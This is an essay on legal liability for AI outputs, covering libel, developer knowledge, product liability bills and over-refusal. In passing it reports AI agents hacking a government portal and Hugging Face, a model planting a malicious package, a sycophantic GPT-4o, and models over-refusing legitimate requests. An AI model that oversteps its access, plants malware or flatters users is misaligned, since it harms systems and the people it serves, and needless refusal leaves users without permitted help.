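A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and their results. OpenAI's April 2025 card for the models o3 and o4-mini includes PersonQA, a test that asks factual questions about people. The older o1 model made things up 16 per cent of the time, o3 33 per cent and o4-mini 48 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the card shows the kind of thing a developer can know. OpenAI knew in advance that the models often said false things about people, though nobody could tell from the card which people they would libel.

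No telegraph company was in that position. The closest case is *Primrose*, where Western Union knew that its operators would sometimes garble a message. But the operators' mistakes altered words the customer had supplied, and were no more likely on one subject than another.

Developers may cite *Taamneh* and *Cox*, which held that knowing in general that some customers do wrong doesn't make a company a party to the wrongdoing. But a system card describes the developer's own model, and the law has long treated a company's knowledge of its product differently from its knowledge of its customers. For example, a car maker that knows one in a thousand of its brakes will fail can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know which cars had them.

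In a libel suit, what has to be proved would depend on who was suing. A private person such as Marsh generally has to show only carelessness, and releasing a model to answer questions about people after a test has shown how often it invents the answers is decent evidence of that. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. No one at OpenAI had ever seen the sentence about Mark Walters, so OpenAI didn't know it was false. Whether it was reckless is a closer question. A gossip columnist who knew that a third of her items were false would be reckless about each of them, unless, perhaps, she told her readers so.

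That proviso matters because a system card is also a warning. It shows both what the developer knew and that the developer disclosed it. The disclosure would count for more if people read it. The parent in request B almost certainly hasn't read it, and a warning to the parent doesn't protect Marsh's reputation among the people the parent talks to.

Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, rests on general knowledge of this sort. Bond reports that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so the only ruling so far is about which court will hear it.

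Not everything a developer learns ends up in a card. A jury could treat the testers' vague unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o as a reason to test further, but calling that unease knowledge of the harm that followed would be harsh.

### The reward for not looking

The best argument against liability for knowledge is that it punishes companies for looking for problems. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can describe a flag, a ban and an argument among staff because OpenAI scanned its users' conversations. A company that scanned nothing would have had none of these to explain. System cards create the same problem, since a developer that never ran PersonQA would have no 33 per cent figure for a lawyer to cite. Prodigy also faced it in *Stratton Oakmont*.

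The "reason to know" standard is supposed to keep developers from benefiting from ignorance, because it covers what a careful company would have found. A developer that switched off its classifiers would still be responsible for what they would have detected. But the plaintiff has to prove what that was, which is close to impossible if the company deletes conversations quickly, so the standard reduces the advantage of ignorance without removing it.

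It helps somewhat that the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits blame OpenAI for what it did after it looked, not for looking. If a court excused a company that had read the conversation and made a reasonable decision, even one that turned out badly, looking would carry much less legal risk. The 1961 law on gambling lines gave telephone companies similar protection when they acted on official notice. But if companies are liable only for staying silent, a cautious one will report everyone its software flags, and the police will receive reports on the thousand innocent people along with the 89.

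Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the ones who make money from them. In the telegraph cases, the evidence of what the company knew was a form the operator had read, and the jury could read it too. The evidence of what a chatbot company knew is in its logs, test results and internal messages, which outsiders usually see only after someone has been hurt and a judge has ordered their release.

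## What each answer requires of those who train models

Judges decide who should pay for a harmful answer after the model has given it, but a developer decides during training what the model will do when someone asks it to polish an accusation, look up a private person or invent a scandal. The three views of whose speech an output is would lead the developer to train quite different models.

On the carrier view, the developer's duties are mainly to the user. The developer should pass on the user's message faithfully, serve everyone on the same terms, as telegraph companies had to, and act once it has proper notice of a wrongful use. It would breach these duties if its model toned down the letter in request A or declined to work on it, just as a telegraph clerk would have breached his by rewriting a telegram he found unkind. Training a model to express opinions would also be a breach, because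 a carrier should not add its own views to a customer's message.

On the developer-speech view, the developer, like any author, must take care that its statements are true and consider the harm they may do. It should train the model not to accuse anyone without a source, and correct mistakes. It owes the user very little, and like a magazine, it may hold opinions, refuse subjects and be openly partisan.

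If the output is nobody's speech, the developer has a manufacturer's duties to design the model sensibly, test it, warn about its dangers and withdraw it if it proves unsafe. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o when it restored the earlier one. A manufacturer owes a duty of care to bystanders as well as customers, so Ellen Marsh is like a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes.

| Developer's role | Request A (correct a letter) | Request B ("Who is Ellen Marsh?") | Request C (invent a ruinous story) |
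|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Correct the grammar and change nothing else | No duty fits, because the user sent no message | Refuse, because the request reveals the lie |
| Author | Help or decline, as it chooses, but don't help with a known lie | State only what it has good grounds to believe | Refuse |
| Manufacturer | Weigh how much harm the help adds | Test for invented accusations, reduce them, warn users, and withdraw the model if they persist | Build safeguards against a misuse it can foresee |

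The views differ least on request C. Even the judges most lenient toward telegraph companies did not excuse a clerk who knew he was sending a malicious lie.

### The user or the person named

The letter in request A could come from Marsh's enemy or from a colleague who has found forged receipts, and the model can't tell which, because the text might be identical. Developers who train their models to refuse such letters protect Marsh from her enemy, but they also protect real embezzlers from honest colleagues.

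Loyalty to the user seems the better rule here, because correcting the letter adds little to the harm it could do. The enemy could post it uncorrected and do nearly as much damage, but a colleague who writes badly may need the help to be taken seriously. Marsh can still sue whoever sent the letter.

The balance changes when the user wants more than grammar. A lawyer must argue a client's case as well as the facts allow but may not invent a witness. A model trained on the same rule could put the colleague's evidence in a better order and make the letter more persuasive, but it would not add receipts the user never mentioned. This is close to Judge Kozinski's test of material contribution, and it would exclude most of what the user wants in request C.

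### Neutral or safe

A duty of equal service conflicts with a duty to refuse harm, because refusing means judging what the user intends. The conflict is mild for requests about chemical weapons, since a developer can refuse them from everyone. It is much sharper when a user asks, as Zhang and colleagues did, for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. A telegraph company would have sent the essay, while a magazine could have turned it down. To justify refusing, a manufacturer would have to show that the essay was dangerous as a faulty brake is, which seems a stretch.

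The US government already requires the AI models it buys to be neutral. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies must apply it. Models that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily find out about them.

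Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to add these principles to their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a document such as a model card, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Energy Department sent its purchasing staff instructions in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026). The guidance is milder in tone than the order's title, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to the way the government would treat high-risk contracts.

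These rules borrow from all three views. They treat the model as a tool, forbid it to take sides as if it were a carrier, and make the developer's intentions matter as if the developer were an author. The ban on intentional bias covers only leanings that someone chose. Buyl and colleagues found political leanings that may come as much from training text as from any decision. A developer could leave those alone without breaking the ban, although its model would hardly be neutral. The two principles can also conflict, since a truthful answer about vaccines takes a side in what some voters regard as a political dispute.

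The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further in a draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the clause, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This makes the carrier view a contract term, without the exception for a message the carrier knows to be wrongful. The draft also kept the ban on intentional bias but dropped the exceptions for prompted and disclosed opinions. GSA reserved the right to run its own tests for bias without showing vendors how they worked.

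GSA's draft clause did not require vendors to retrain a model. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that developers build safety behaviour in through training, so it is hard to separate from a "discretionary policy". A vendor could switch off every filter and still sell a model that refused requests because of its training, and the draft did not make clear whether that would be a breach. Contractors objected to much of the draft. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* (2026), GSA published a substantially revised version and asked for comments by August 3.

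A customer can ask for the product it wants, so the government has more freedom to buy neutral chatbots than to require all chatbots to be neutral. Lyons expects courts to strike down laws that impose viewpoint neutrality. What the government buys may still affect everyone else's chatbots, because a developer that trains one model for all its customers may make it suit the largest of them.

State officials have applied pressure without any such law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answer objectively wrong and described it as consumer misrepresentation, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*. He never sued. He treated the answer as a mislabelled product, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion,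 and the user had asked for one. If the ranking was OpenAI's speech, OpenAI had a right to publish it, but if it was nobody's speech, OpenAI would have had to rely on its users' right to read it.

The Preventing AI Censorship Act, a bill in Congress, would let citizens sue over this sort of pressure from federal employees. It would not have covered Bailey, who worked for a state. As of August 3, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

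### Judging a model that has no intentions

Liability often depends on what someone meant or knew, and a model has no intentions in the ordinary human sense. If courts required proof of intent, companies could escape responsibility by handing work to machines. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI by objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do.

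Courts could do this by presuming that a model intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or by ignoring intention and requiring reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it. Where the law would require proof that a human defendant was reckless, the company behind a model would be liable for mere carelessness. If a human would already owe more than reasonable care, as a financial adviser owes strict loyalty, a company that used a model for the job would owe the same.

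On defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a model to a badly designed product rather than to a journalist, because people expect a journalist to investigate before publishing and a model only predicts text. In their view, its designers should choose training text carefully, build filters, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as new problems appear. Designers should also warn users when a model is especially likely to be wrong, or when its errors are especially likely to do damage, but a warning doesn't excuse careless design. They must plan for foreseeable misuse, since any sensible designer knows that some users will try to use a model to defame people. If one company pretrains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each owes a duty suited to its role.

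Users have duties as well. Someone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would count as having actual malice. Anyone else who asks for such material should check it before spreading it.

Under this approach, Mark Walters would have had to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly, rather than that the company knew or suspected the chatbot's statements about him were false. He would probably still have lost, because the judge found no negligence and no harm, but other public figures would have an easier case against a chatbot company than against a newspaper. American law makes public figures prove actual malice so that the fear of lawsuits doesn't keep people out of public debate, and Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which cannot be afraid. They argue that a listener's right doesn't change this, because the public's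 interest in hearing a malicious libel has never protected its publisher.

That defence leaves out the developer, which does respond to the threat of damages. A developer can train its model to avoid a subject, and readers then lose whatever the model would have told them about it. So the objective standard has to be justified by its effects on developers and readers, and software's lack of feelings doesn't settle that.

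Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to speak of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat a model's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the model a legal person. These factors might suit the hacking incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 worked step by step, registering an account and planting a malicious package. But Ayres and Balkin's presumption would lead to much the same result with less argument, since anyone who plants malicious software can foresee that someone will install it.

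### Care for what was chosen, noticed or unforeseen

Courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would probably have prevented. Invented numbers show how that might work for request B. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day about private people, and one answer in 10,000 contains a false and serious accusation, which makes 100 a day. If one in fifty of those does real damage, averaging $20,000, the harm comes to $40,000 a day.

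The developer could have the model search for a source before answering, at a cost of one cent per question, or $10,000 a day. If the search removed nine accusations in ten, it would prevent $36,000 of harm a day, so leaving it out would be careless. The developer could also train the model to refuse every question about a private person. That would prevent all $40,000 of harm, but if each answer is worth ten cents to the person who asked, users would lose $100,000 a day. On these numbers, reasonable care requires the search but not the refusal.

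This method works best for a disposition that the developer noticed, because the developer then has a rate to use in the calculation. Even a vague warning can justify a small precaution, such as another week of testing before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 is easier to defend, because the difference between the versions in alignment tests was within the usual variation. But Anthropic was about to run an exercise in which its models would break into computer systems, and checking that the exercise was really cut off from the internet would have taken little effort compared with the possible damage.

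A developer can hardly call a disposition an accident if it chose to train the model to have it. It also has a duty to find out what else the model learns from that training. Betley's group showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make its answers worse on unrelated subjects, so a company that fine-tunes a model on one kind of answer should test it on others.

Developers can't train a model specifically against a disposition they haven't foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law and autonomous agents, argues that they can still be responsible for a harm even if nobody could have predicted how it came about. In ordinary negligence a defendant doesn't have to foresee exactly how an accident will happen, as long as it could foresee that kind of harm. OpenAI may not have expected an agent researching medical spending to break into a government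 portal, but by then it knew that agents sometimes exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Care in such cases means limiting what a model can reach, watching what it does and being able to stop it quickly. Some harm will still happen even when a company is careful, and under a negligence rule the victims would bear those losses themselves.

### What a behaviour specification commits a company to

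A published behaviour specification could matter in court as a promise, as the standard of care, or as evidence of what the developer intended.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is awkward to treat as a promise, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always follow it and few users have read it. If every departure counted as a broken promise, developers would replace detailed documents with vague ones or stop publishing them, and outsiders would know less about how models are supposed to behave. A specific advertising claim, such as that a chatbot never invents facts about people, is different because customers may rely on it. In federal contracts, documents like the *Model Spec* already work partly as promises, since the budget office wants agencies to treat the transparency requirements as a condition of payment.

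If courts used a developer's specification as the standard of care, each company would set its own standard. A developer that demanded little of its model would be in breach less often than one that aimed high. The Fourth Circuit avoided this problem in the second *Lesesne* case by holding that a clerk's breach of Western Union's own rule could neither create liability nor remove it. A specification can still help show that a precaution was known and practical. If OpenAI wrote down how a model should handle false premises, for example, it can't easily claim that nobody had thought of them.

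A specification is most useful as evidence of the developer's intent. A model that follows a written rule is behaving as its developer chose. If it breaks the rule, the specification supports the developer's claim that it wanted something else, but only if its training and release decisions are consistent with that claim. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users broke OpenAI's own rule, but a court should give more weight to how OpenAI trained and released the model than to the specification.

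The neutrality rules give developers one more reason to publish. A partisan judgment doesn't breach OMB's principle if users can readily find out about it, so a developer with political commitments is safer if it publishes them.

### Product liability bills and the EU directive

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make the manufacturer's duties federal law. It would classify every AI system as a product and let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect is strict, so the developer pays even if it took all possible care.

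In the bill, "design" covers the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that emerge from the intended development process. A developer therefore could not easily argue that an unforeseen disposition was not part of the design. An express warranty includes any promise or description relating to the product, and a behaviour specification might well count as one.

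Unlike most product liability law, the bill covers harm to reputation. To win a design claim, Marsh would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the model was not reasonably safe without it. If a rival company's model accused her much less often in the swap test, that model could serve as the alternative.

The bill also defines a deployer broadly enough to include someone using a model for personal purposes. The user in request C could therefore face a developer's liability for deliberately misusing the model. Developers and deployers could not use their terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably.

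Durbin and Hawley say in their bill's findings that the bill works "without implicating expressive speech". That is doubtful when the claim is for damage to Marsh's reputation, because only words could have caused it. Congress can call a model's answer a product, but judges will still decide whether the First Amendment protects it.

In August 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed the bill as only introduced, nearly a year after its sponsors filed it. It gives the same status to the RISE Act, which would instead give some developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions. Newer proposals focus on agents and large disasters. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports on a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. In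 October Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care in design, but Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes its aim as preventing "catastrophic risks", which would not help a libelled bookkeeper.

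The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit it. That defence would matter most when a model has dispositions its developer did not foresee.

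The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover harm to reputation, so it wouldn't help Marsh, whose best route in Europe would be a claim like the one the Munich publishers won. It may not cover bad advice either, because its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that gave the same advice would count as a malfunctioning program or whether its advice would be treated as information, like the column.

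### Would developers just refuse?

The main objection to all these duties is that developers would meet them by answering less. Tone (2026) makes this argument for FIRE in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* He relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after trusting its mushroom guide. The court reasoned that the defect was in the book's ideas, not the printed object, and that the threat of liability would discourage people from writing about practical subjects. Tone thinks the danger is greater for AI, because a developer can't check each answer and would have to block whole subjects. He cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

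He gives no measurements of refusals, but there is at least one example. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. In late 2024, Ars Technica reported, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write his name or the names of several other people. This protected Hood, but it also kept ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

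The invented numbers from request B show why a developer might refuse questions even when answering them would do more good than harm. Suppose the developer earns 1.2 cents per answer, or $12,000 a day, and spends $10,000 a day searching for sources. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the $4,000 of harm that the searches fail to prevent, and would lose $2,000 a day. It would do better to refuse every question, although users would lose answers worth $100,000, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only a small share of the benefit. If it were liable only for carelessness, it would owe nothing once it had searched, and could keep answering at a profit of $2,000 a day.

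So the objection is much stronger against strict liability than against the negligence standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for defamation. Defenders of strict liability can answer that the developer could charge 0.4 cents more per question and pay the victims, though that would be hard for a free chatbot. Under the negligence rule, someone in Marsh's position would go uncompensated about every five days. In real cases, a careful developer also can't be sure that a jury will find it careful, and it pays lawyers even when it wins.

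Not all over-refusal comes from fear of lawsuits. All five OpenAI models in Zhang and colleagues' study refused the vaccine essay, though nobody seems to have sued over such an essay. Competition limits how far lawsuits can push developers toward refusal, since a developer whose models refused too much would lose customers to one whose models didn't.

*Winter* is also a weaker precedent than Tone suggests. The publisher in that case imported the mushroom guide and neither wrote nor edited it, so its role was closer to a bookshop's than an author's. A developer that writes its own mushroom advice would have trouble claiming the same position.

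Tone accepts that tort law can deal with agents that damage property, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The dispute is about words that hurt people. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Volokh objects that a jury could equally find Shakespeare unreasonable for romanticizing teenage suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character Technologies, answers that no child has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine. Each picks an example that suits his side. Developers could be required to test how their chatbots talk to children over months of conversation without any effect on *Romeo and Juliet*, but a rule that made them pay whenever a sad story preceded a death would also cover the play.
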